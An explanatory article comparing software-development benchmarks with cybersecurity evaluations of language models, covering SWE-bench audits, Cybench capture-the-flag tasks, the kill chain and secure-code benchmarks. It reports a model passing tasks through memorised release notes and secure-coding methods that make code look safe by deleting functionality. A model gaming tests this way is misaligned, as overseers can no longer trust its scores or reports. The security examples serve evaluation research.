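# Evaluating language models for cybersecurity: what is missing compared with software-development benchmarks

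## What do coding benchmarks and cybersecurity evaluations each test?

A language model is a program that produces text, including code and computer commands, so the same model can write, repair or attack software. An evaluation tests a model by giving it an input and grading its output according to a rule. A benchmark is a fixed set of these tests with a common scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Coding benchmarks measure how well models write and repair software. Cybersecurity evaluations measure how well they attack or defend computer systems, with tasks as different as breaking a cipher and reading the logs of a breached network.

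Coding benchmarks and cybersecurity evaluations can look similar because in both, the model often receives a directory of code and a short instruction, and a program grades the result. Following one task of each kind from start to finish shows how similar they actually are.

### A coding task: the Sphinx bug

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from the records of open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Users there report faults and request features in short texts called issues, and other people respond with proposed code changes called pull requests. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular projects written in Python. They kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the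 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

One of the tasks concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for other software. A user had reported that a Sphinx extension misformatted a section headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. The report included the code that the user suspected and examples that reproduced the fault. The model received this report, some instructions and the full contents of the files changed in the human-written fix, 1,558 lines in all. It had to return a patch, a file that lists the lines to alter, without seeing the tests.

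The model, which Jimenez and colleagues had trained for the purpose, edited the right function. But its patch made the function behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the human repair checks the setting first. One of the project's tests checks the documentation that Sphinx produces when the setting is off, and that test failed. The task therefore counted as unresolved without anyone having to read the patch, and the model received no credit for finding the right function.

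The Sphinx task is typical of SWE-bench. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, while the average human fix changes about 33. Besides the tests that must change from failing to passing, a median of 51 others check that existing functions still work. In the original experiments, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now puts leading models above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), OpenAI and the SWE-bench team created this version after vague descriptions and overly specific tests came to light.

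### A security task: the flag behind the login

Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), a teaching exercise in security, can also be turned into benchmarks. In a CTF, the player solves a security puzzle to recover a hidden string, the flag. This usually requires finding a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break a system's security, and writing an exploit, which is code or a sequence of actions that uses the vulnerability to do something forbidden. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) turned 40 such puzzles from four competitions for human teams into a benchmark for language models.

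One puzzle, MOTP (for "multiple one-time password"), consists of a small website with a login page. The model is told to capture the flag on the server and receives the server's address and a copy of the site's source files. The copy contains a dummy flag, while the real one is on the server. The instructions don't describe the site's two faults: the files contain a valid username and password, and a programming error lets a visitor get past the one-time passwords. A player who notices both can combine them into an exploit, log in and read the flag.

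The model works as an agent, repeatedly using tools, seeing the results and deciding the next step. In Cybench, the model writes a command, which runs on an isolated machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. The output goes into the model's memory, which holds the starting instructions and the last three exchanges, and the model writes its next command. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches the step limit. A program then compares the submitted string with the flag and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

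Because such a mark leaves out much of what happened, Zhang and colleagues also broke each puzzle into intermediate questions. In one guided run on MOTP, GPT-4o correctly named the file with the leaked credentials, named the wrong file for the login flaw, and answered the remaining questions correctly, including the flag. It scored four out of five on the steps and full marks for capturing the flag. The researchers rated difficulty by the fastest human team's time in the competition, which ranged from 2 minutes for the easiest puzzle to 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest. Without the intermediate questions, the 2024 models solved no puzzle that had taken people longer than 11 minutes. That limit does not describe current models.

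The Sphinx repair and the MOTP break-in are both graded by a check that a machine can run in moments and repeat at will. Anthropic calls this kind of check a deterministic grader and considers it natural for coding, where it can test whether the code runs and the tests pass. Checking for the flag is just as easy in security. In both fields, as Anthropic points out, a test of an agent measures the model and its harness together. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits during the test. A poor score may therefore mean a weak model, or a capable one with a clumsy set of tools.

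### Where the two part

The Sphinx issue describes what the software should do, and the tests check for that behavior automatically. The model has to change the program so that it does what its users want. In MOTP, the login page already works as its maker intended for an honest visitor with the right passwords. The flaw is in something else the page does, which nobody intended or wrote down.

In an invented example from Anthropic's guide, an agent must fix a login that lets people in when the password field is empty. The graders include tests to check that the login rejects both an empty password and a missing one. This is a security problem, but it has the form of an ordinary coding task because somebody has already discovered the flaw and can say what the software should do instead. There are no such tests for discovering the flaw, because writing them would require knowing it already.

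A CTF avoids this difficulty because the puzzle's author knows there is a way in, and Zhang and colleagues included a script with every Cybench task that proves it can be solved. A person who searches real software has no such assurance. If the search finds nothing, the software may be sound or the search may have been poor, and the result does not show which. Such a search aims to find a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) note in a Google DeepMind study, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, that finding one can take an expert months. Some Cybench tasks involve vulnerabilities from real software, but these are already public, so solving them shows skill with known flaws and is only weak evidence of skill with unknown ones.

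Security work also often involves an opponent. An intruder in a company's network faces people and programs that watch for odd behaviour, close holes and cut off access, and the intruder changes tactics in response. A model repairing Sphinx faces no such opposition. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore want evaluations to include adversarial defences, noisy data and limited information. MOTP has none of these. Its server does not react to repeated attempts, and the agent can read its source code. In this respect, MOTP is closer to the coding benchmark than to a real intrusion. A cyber range, which is a simulated network of several machines in which an attack or a defence runs from start to finish, can supply some of what is missing.

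The same success rate can mean different things for coding and for cyberattacks. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in a number of attempts from the chance that it succeeds every time. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten would be close to useless as a programming assistant. Over ten independent attempts, however, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, which may be enough for an attacker. This figure somewhat overstates an attacker's chances, because attempts on a guarded system are not independent. A failed attempt can alert the defenders and spoil the next.

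Finally, breaking in is only one part of an attack. Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain, the stages from gathering information on the target to the attacker's final goal. A common version is the Cyberattack Chain, or Cyber Kill Chain, of the defence company Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages, which appear below largely as Runestone Academy's *Cyber Killchain*, a textbook section, defines them, with the last filled in from the cases that Rodriguez and colleagues collected:

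1. Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares a malicious program or file.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets it to the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the malicious code runs and uses a vulnerability.
5. Installation: the attacker secures a lasting foothold on the system.
6. Command and control: the attacker steers the compromised system from a distance.
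7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, such as finding and copying sensitive documents.

MOTP belongs almost wholly to the fourth stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that this is typical, with evaluations focusing heavily on exploitation and covering reconnaissance, staying hidden and keeping a foothold comparatively little. Attackers use AI for a wider range of tasks. Google's records of attempted misuse, from which the study drew more than 12,000 instances, include research on a target's staff and infrastructure, help with malicious scripts and the automatic removal of data from email accounts. A test that ends when the model finds the flag would not measure much of this.

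### The 2024 white paper

Some of these problems had been described before Cybench appeared, in *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks*, published in February 2024 by OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that works with the US Department of Defense. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity*, they objected that people judged models mostly by exam questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo had done very well on a common exam in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The result showed that the model could reproduce facts, but not whether it could apply them in the right order and weigh one course of action against another.

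One proposal is to test models on the same three levels as a human specialist. Theoretical knowledge is what a textbook contains. Practical knowledge is the ability to solve self-contained problems, and a puzzle like MOTP fits this level well. Applied knowledge is the ability to reach a broader objective in an open-ended situation, where nobody has defined the problem beforehand. Separating the levels is useful because a result on one is easily mistaken for a result on the next.

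The paper contains 14 recommendations in four groups, which OODA Loop, a technology and security publication, reprinted from the SEI's own summary:

- Define the real-world task. Evaluators should write down how people do the work, treat existing datasets with caution, and decide whether they are interested in a model on its own or in a person working with one.
- Represent the task appropriately. A narrow piece of a job should not stand for the whole, and the model needs a system it can interact with. It should have the aids that a person would have at work, without the simplifications of a classroom exam.
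- Make the evaluation robust. This means settling the grading in advance and varying names and wording, which can throw a model off where a person would hardly notice. It also means watching for contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Public databases of vulnerabilities make that a particular worry in security.
- Frame the results appropriately. Evaluators should report best and worst cases, test several models where they can, and keep their claims narrow. A model that spots a flaw in a single function has not shown that it can find one in a live web application whose source code it may be unable to see.

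Much of this was not possible at the time. Carnegie Mellon University reports that a proper evaluation would need thousands or even millions of questions, and that software could already generate them for factual tests. The tools to generate enough practical scenarios, and to let a model interact with a running system, did not yet exist. Such tools exist now. One of them, Cybench, appeared six months later. It lets a model interact with a running system, but it has only 40 hand-picked puzzles, far fewer than the thousands needed.

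Lau also wanted evaluators to look beyond the model to the larger system that contains it, or to how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. This improvement is usually called uplift. An agent's score on a puzzle does not measure uplift, because it includes no such comparison.

### Capability and risk

The last of the 14 recommendations is to make clear whether a test concerns capability or risk. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, whether or not anyone would use it that way. A risk evaluation estimates likely harm by combining a capability result with assumptions about attackers, their targets, the model's own conduct and its safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what a deployed model will help with. Both SWE-bench and Cybench produce capability results.

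Phishing shows how far a model's capability can diverge from the harm that results. A phishing email tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, and several studies had found that language models write such emails well. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found no surge in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although capability alone would have suggested one. The complaint centre of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation recorded no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an independent non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that had given away domain names.

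If losing free domain names hurts phishers more than having a language model write their emails helps them, writing was probably never what held them back. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that some scammers write crude messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of fluent writing would measure the wrong skill. Criminals could also write phishing emails before language models existed, and the text is a small part of an operation that still needs infrastructure and expertise, so on this reasoning even a model that writes them very well adds little risk.

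The evidence is weaker than the reasoning. Counts of reported attacks do not show who wrote the emails, how many readers were deceived or how much money they lost. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. The figures also end in 2024, so they do not show how much models released since then have contributed to phishing.

The two researchers also tested a use of AI that developers had already seen among attackers, which was asking a chatbot for help with small technical jobs. They wrote 100 neutrally worded requests, each modelled on a known attack technique, and gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90 to 99% of the requests and answered 33 to 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda called the danger moderate because the help sped up familiar techniques without opening new ones, and because a complete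 novice still could not carry out an attack with it. The percentages are rough measurements, since part of the grading relied on matching expected strings. The "moderate" rating is a judgement based on them, and a reader with different assumptions about attackers could reach a different one.

They also consider the objection to their whole approach that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so it may be wiser to measure many of them and treat the results as an early warning. They answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. That is a reason to choose tests with likely harm in mind, but broad testing is still useful. They say their verdict on the chatbots could change if a model with much higher accuracy and no safety training became free to download. Researchers would need a capability evaluation to notice such a model.

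## Why do so many evaluations test coding?

Counts of existing benchmarks suggest that evaluations lean towards coding, though how far depends on what the researchers counted. In the broadest comparison, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks with the work that people in the United States do for a living. The tasks were overwhelmingly in the "Computer and Mathematical" occupational group, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

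To make the comparison, the researchers used O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. They arranged it as a tree, with 23 job families at the top, occupations below them and single tasks at the bottom. Preparing adjusting journal entries, for example, belongs to accountants, who belong to business and financial operations. A second tree sorted work by activity, such as getting information or dealing with other people. The researchers gave GPT-5 both trees and the instructions for each benchmark task, and it named every branch that applied. Because many benchmarks repeat similar tasks, they sampled the large ones in batches of five and stopped once new batches added hardly any new branches. In total, GPT-5 sorted 10,288 tasks, about one in seven.

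The main text describes a check of 90 random examples, in which two human annotators and the model agreed on 90.9% of the occupational labels and 89.3% of the activity labels. An appendix describes a different check, with three graduate students and 20 examples from each benchmark, and gives 92% and 93%. It is unclear how the two checks relate. An error rate of around one in ten could not produce such a lopsided result by itself, though, and some of the disagreements had no right answer. For example, an instruction to build a music recommendation system could count as media work or as programming.

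The study measures effort by the number of tasks, so it does not record how often developers run a benchmark or how much they spend on it. It also cannot separate security from coding, because the US classification puts information security analysts in the same group as programmers. A benchmark of hacking tasks would therefore have counted as "Computer and Mathematical".

The list of 43 benchmarks includes SWE-bench and several of its descendants but no benchmark devoted to security. Security benchmarks did exist when the researchers drew up the list. Cybench, which also tests agents, had been public for about a year and a half, and the number of cybersecurity tests was growing quickly. The omission therefore suggests that coding was getting more attention than security.

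Security looks less neglected if we count only benchmarks for software work. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) covers 291 benchmarks released before June 2025, about three quarters of them from 2022 or later. Of the 291, 124 dealt with tasks such as writing, translating and summarising code. Another 111 dealt with software quality, a category that includes both ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities, and only 36 of those concerned bugs. But a vulnerability benchmark can test much less than the ability to carry out an attack. Devign, for instance, consists of 25,872 changes to C programs, and a model only has to recognise those that contain a vulnerability.

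Coding is less dominant among the general tests that developers report than among tests of agents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) sorts the benchmarks that eight leading developers report into seven groups, including knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Coding is one of the groups, with three benchmarks, but cybersecurity has no group of its own.

### Easy to grade and easy to collect

Wang and colleagues attribute the focus on coding to "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers favour work that is easy to describe in a written instruction and to check automatically. They inferred this from the fields that the benchmarks cover and did not test it against other explanations. Several other causes are plausible, but they are also inferences, and the strength of the evidence for them varies.

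Automatic checking makes coding tests easy to repeat. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified*, a public collection of results on the benchmark of the same name, holds 67,000 graded outcomes from 134 systems on 500 tasks. Grading them by hand, at ten minutes a patch, would take one person more than five years of full-time work. Trained reviewers do judge the answers for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, an approach that OpenAI calls resource-intensive in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

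However, checking whether a model has captured the flag in a security puzzle is just as easy as checking code. Ease of checking therefore helps explain why coding gets more attention than management or law, but much less why it gets more than security puzzles.

The supply of tasks better explains that difference. The issues, repairs and tests on GitHub already provide most of what a benchmark needs, so Jimenez and colleagues could automate most of the filtering for SWE-bench, whereas Zhang and colleagues picked the puzzles in Cybench by hand. A public record of a vulnerability doesn't usually come with a working copy of the vulnerable system or a program that recognises a successful break-in, so someone has to build both.

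Other researchers could then reuse the method. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) lists several successors. SWE-bench-Live continually and automatically collects new issues, Multi-SWE-bench adds languages such as C++ and Rust, and SWT-Bench requires the model to write a test that reproduces a reported fault rather than fix it.

Benchmarks are scarce where the raw material is private, which supports this explanation. Before writing a program, companies record what it should do in requirements documents, which they keep confidential. Hu and colleagues found only 25 benchmarks for requirements and design, and attribute the shortage to this secrecy. Much of the research still relies on old collections such as PROMISE, a set of 625 requirements from 2007. Requirements are as much a part of software work as repairs are, so a general interest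 in software cannot explain the gap. The lack of public data can, but requirements are also harder to grade automatically, and the two causes are difficult to separate.

### Training, sales and announcements

Automatically graded tasks can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A repository with tests supplies both the task and the score. Researchers have built several training collections from such repositories. SWE-Gym uses real GitHub issues and comes with the necessary software installed. R2E-Gym derives problem descriptions from recorded code changes, while SWE-smith adds new bugs to working code.

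Zhu and colleagues compared the effects of training on these collections using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that initially solved 1.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The version trained on SWE-Gym solved 10.6%, and the one trained on R2E-Gym solved 19.0%. On SWT-Bench, which tests a different skill, the original model solved 0.72%, and the two trained versions solved 1.45% and 0.72%. Training on tasks like those in SWE-bench therefore raised the SWE-bench score many times over but barely helped with a related task. The researchers were promoting a rival method, in which models invent whole projects to practise on. The version trained that way solved 17.0% of SWE-bench Verified and 4.48% of SWT-Bench.

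Developers therefore have a reason to want ever more tasks of this form, which can be used for either testing or training. This demand may also have drawn evaluators towards coding, though this is an inference. The influence may equally run the other way, with training collections imitating SWE-bench because developers already wanted to do well on it.

The evidence that commercial demand led to more coding evaluations is less direct. Companies that sell coding assistants have an obvious interest in measuring how well those products work. *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 representative models for coding tasks, and all but one, Grok 4, had some link to a programming editor or a plugin. But the survey was about coding, so its list was bound to include models that programmers use. The list shows that these products exist, but it doesn't show that demand for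 them determined which benchmarks researchers built.

Model announcements probably help keep established tests in use. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified has become a standard metric in the release of leading models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) collects scores on it for 34 models from 10 developers. It notes that scores for the leading models come mostly from their developers, and that independent checks follow weeks or months later. If a developer leaves out a familiar test, readers can't easily compare its model with the others.

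Researchers also use these tables to choose which benchmarks to study. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took its benchmarks from the headline tables of five recent release reports, keeping those that at least two reports cited. This is a sensible way to find the tests that matter most to developers, but it brings more study to tests already in the tables and leaves others to get attention some other way.

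OpenAI has stated a further reason to test coding, which is to assess risk. It wrote in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that the ability to complete software tasks autonomously was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Coding scores therefore contributed directly to OpenAI's assessment of the risk that a model could act on its own, which is different from skill at attacking computers.

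### Flaws in the leading coding benchmarks

Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 give reason to doubt that security tests should copy coding benchmarks, despite the attention those benchmarks receive. The first, in February, covered SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had created this benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and keeping 500 that seemed sound. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

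OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the task description did not specify. For example, the tests for one task from a program called Pylint require a function with a particular name that the description never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy, for instance, describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

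The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, which is still enough to distort the highest scores. If all 82 were impossible to solve honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best result at the time.

Some models passed such tasks anyway, partly because of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a setting that the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from Django's later release notes.

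To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different approaches to draw out what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. The results show that each model had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to its score.

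Even the number of tasks in the test has varied. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489, because some tasks would not run reliably on their equipment. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks would score about 72% on all 500 if it failed the other 23. A difference of that size could account for half of the six months' progress that OpenAI described.

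OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro until something better came along. The new test seemed to address the right problems. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* set out to correct weaknesses including contamination, a narrow range of tasks and oversimplified problems. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while Verified has only Python. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track Pro as well.

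The recommendation lasted less than five months. On 8 July, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports, OpenAI withdrew it. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter had first marked 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents that could run the code and inspect past attempts, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. They found four main kinds of fault:

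- The tests are too strict and reject solutions that work.
- The description leaves out something that the tests require and that a programmer could not reasonably guess.
- The tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes.
- The description is misleading and points towards the wrong behaviour.

Overly strict tests make a model look worse than it is, and tests that cover too little make it look better. The published figures suggest that both happen. The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are free of known faults. It must therefore have passed at least 105 faulty tasks, or at least 56 by the agents' count. Some of these passes may be good solutions, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which. There could also be more faulty tasks, since the detailed reviews covered only those the filter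 had marked.

OpenAI has a stake in the results of these benchmarks because it competes on them. But it published worked examples from the first audit that anyone can compare with the public tasks, and the audit faulted a benchmark that the company had promoted for a year and a half. The findings also concern the features that made coding benchmarks attractive. Programmers write tests to check one change and discuss the details with each other at length, so the tests were never meant to judge every solution that could be written from a short description. The public repositories that supply the tasks also supply training data.

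No single benchmark has become the new standard. When OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro, it named no successor and called for new tests that experienced developers write specifically for evaluating models. That would mean giving up much of the easy supply of tasks from GitHub. Pro is still in use, and *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) starts from Anthropic's reported scores on it.

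That study followed programmers who switched to a newer model and compared their pull requests from the week before its release with those from the week after. Across five such upgrades, the newer models scored higher on SWE-bench Pro, but the rate at which projects merged the programmers' changes into their code did not rise. One explanation is that the benchmark does not represent real work well. Another is that the older model could already do most of what programmers asked of it. Programmers tend to give models simple, clearly described tasks, and the size and type of their requests did not change after the upgrade. In that case, the newer model may still be better at hard problems, but programmers had only a week to discover what else it could do.

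## Do coding benchmarks show whether the code is secure?

A coding benchmark such as SWE-bench accepts a patch when the project's tests pass. Those tests check whether the program works as intended on the inputs they include. A vulnerability usually appears only on other inputs, so a patch can pass every test and still contain one.

Suppose a model has to add a search by author to an online bookshop. The shop's catalogue is in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. The model's code pastes whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a command and sends the result to the database. The test searches for "Austen" and checks that two particular books come back. They do, so the patch passes.

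A search for O'Brien fails with an error. SQL uses the apostrophe to mark where a piece of text ends, so the database reads the name as ending after the O and tries to run the rest as part of the command. Someone who chose the text carefully could use this flaw, called SQL injection, to make the database reveal or change other records. A safe version sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database uses the text only as a search term. Both versions return the same two books for Austen, so the test gives the same result for both.

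### Scanning the code for known patterns

The easiest way to judge security is static analysis, in which a program scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark from Meta, uses this method. The researchers wrote 189 rules to detect 50 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue, in eight programming languages. They used these rules to find insecure passages in open-source code and turned each one into a task. The model had to either continue the code from the ten lines before the passage or write code from a description of what the passage did. The researchers then ran the same rules over the model's answer.

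Rules for detecting insecure code flagged, on average, 30% of the answers from seven models in the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. To check the rules, the researchers labelled 50 answers in each programming language by hand. Of the answers the rules flagged, 96% were insecure, but the rules caught only 79% of the insecure answers. If those rates held throughout, about 36% of all answers would be insecure.

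CyberSecEval judged the quality of a model's code by how closely it resembled the original code, without testing whether it worked. Models that scored higher on this measure tended to write less secure code. Bhatt and colleagues suspected that models that learn more from their training data also learn more of the insecure coding practices in it. That may be true, but the measure would produce some of this pattern by itself, because the researchers had chosen the original passages for being insecure. A model that reproduced one closely would score higher on quality and lower on security.

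Later researchers also found faults in the tasks. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reported that CyberSecEval's own scanner flagged only 562 of the benchmark's 1,916 insecure samples, because many were fragments it could not process. In *SECODEPLT* (2024), a language model judged only about 68% of the benchmark's Python tasks to be relevant to security. Both papers promoted a rival benchmark, but anyone can repeat the count of flagged samples.

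### Running the code

Peng and colleagues' CWEval benchmark has 119 short tasks in five languages, covering 31 types of flaw. In one task, the model must write a function that redirects a visitor to a requested web address only if the address belongs to a given site. The functional tests use ordinary addresses, such as a page on music.example.com. The security tests add lookalike addresses, such as attack-example.com, which belongs to someone else. A function that only checks whether the domain ends in "example.com" passes the functional tests but fails the security tests.

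This example also shows why scanning is unreliable. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser from GitHub, catches one unsafe form of the address check when the code spells out the domain, but misses nearly the same check when the code first stores the domain in a variable. A test that runs the function gives the same result for both.

Each CWEval task comes with a secure solution that passes all the tests and an insecure one that passes only the functional tests, which shows that the task can be solved with or without the flaw. The instructions do not mention security, because many users would not think to. GPT-4o mini's single most likely answer worked for 79.8% of the tasks and was also secure for 47.9%, so about four in ten of its working solutions were unsafe. When Peng and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, adding the security tests lowered the scores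 of five models by 29 to 36 percentage points. Adding a one-sentence request for secure code raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for code that both works and is secure from 56.5% to 66.3%.

Writing tests by hand takes a lot of work, so *SECODEPLT* uses a language model to generate more from about 1,600 tasks that people had checked. The model rewords the descriptions and renames parts of the code, producing more than 5,900 tasks in Python, C, C++ and Java that cover 44 types of flaw. The rewording makes memorised answers less useful but adds few new problems, so the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests.

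Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini did best of the six models tested on secure coding. Even these two failed the functional tests on more than half of the C and C++ tasks and about 40% of the Java tasks. A reminder that named the likely security problem helped in every language.

Tests that run the code rarely raise a false alarm about the flaw they target, but they can only catch flaws that someone thought to test for. SeCodePLT's functional tests for C and C++ are also weak. They are automatically generated inputs that the repaired program handled without crashing, so code that returns a wrong result without crashing could pass.

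### Security by deletion

When researchers measure function and security on separate tasks, a model can look safer because its code no longer does what the task requires. SafeCoder, a method for training models to write safer code, seemed to improve security without making the code work less well when its developers tested it this way. But on CWEval, which checks the same code for both, SafeCoder lowered the share of CodeLlama-7B's answers that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%.

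In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (International Conference on Software Engineering, 2026), Dai, Xu and Tao examined SafeCoder and three similar methods for generating secure code on two collections of more than 1,000 tasks each. In one task, the model had to create some files in a folder and write a random digit in each. DeepSeek-Coder's code worked, but it used the folder name without checking it. With CodeGuard+, which steers the model towards secure code as it writes, the model returned a nearly empty function, which counts as secure because it contains no vulnerability.

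In some cases, a method for securing code made DeepSeek-Coder's working code "secure" but stopped it from working. Between 60% and 92% of the inspected cases, depending on the method, came from removing the code that contained the vulnerability. Another test applied one of the methods, PromSec, to GPT-3.5's code. It improved the security scan results, but the share of answers that both worked and passed the scans fell from 32.2% to 24.5%.

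Earlier studies had also relied heavily on CodeQL. For one model trained with SafeCoder, CodeQL rated 98.8% of the answers secure, while two other scanners, Bandit and Bearer, rated 74.8% and 65.4% secure. Dai and colleagues then checked 44 answers from another model by hand and found that each scanner had missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them. Two language models used as judges had a false-alarm rate of nearly 50%. For example, one reported that a program could leak secrets through its logs when the program kept no logs.

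The paper uses two measures that combine correctness and security. Secure-Pass counts an answer only if it passes every functional test and has no detected vulnerability. SAFE, which the paper introduces, gives partial credit to secure code that passes some of the functional tests, because a programmer can often finish code that is nearly right. SAFE is therefore better for evaluating a model that writes first drafts, while Secure-Pass is better when nobody will review the code.

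The study does not settle how secure current models' code is, because most of the models it tested were small and all were old by 2026. Its joint scores also depend on the same three scanners, so they probably still overstate security even with the scanners combined. For one of the collections, a language model wrote the functional tests from a single reference solution, and GPT-4o solved only 8.7% of the tasks. The researchers attributed the low score to the tasks' difficulty, but tests written from one solution could also reject other correct solutions, a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

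### Agents in whole repositories

Coding agents usually work in large existing projects, where they can run the code and revise it. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that tests agents in this setting with 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. To create each task, the researchers found a past vulnerability fix, took the version of the project from before the fix and deleted the feature that contained the flaw. The agent has to write the feature again from a description. The project's existing tests check whether the new code works, and the tests added with the original fix check whether it has the same flaw.

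In one task, Claude Sonnet 4, running in the coding harness SWE-agent, had to write Django's password-checking function. The function returned the right answers, but sometimes sooner than a secure version would. An attacker could use the timing difference to work out which usernames exist. A test that checks only the answer cannot detect this.

The same agent wrote working code for 61% of the tasks and working, secure code for 10.5%, even though every task ended with a general reminder about security. When told exactly which type of flaw to avoid, the agent avoided more of the flaws but broke features it had previously got right, so the secure score stayed at 10.5% and the functional score fell to 56%. The conference version of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* revises the main scores from 61% and 10.5% to 57% and 11.8%.

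Endor Labs, a company that sells software-security products, has since tested newer agents on the same benchmark, SusVibes. The table combines results from the original study, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, an earlier Endor Labs post and a summary by the company Hyrax (2026). In SusVibes, code counts as secure only if it also works.

| Agent | Tested | Working | Secure | Source |
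|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 61.0% | 10.5% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 69.8% | 10.1% | Endor Labs |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.4% | 7.8% | Endor Labs |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | Endor Labs |
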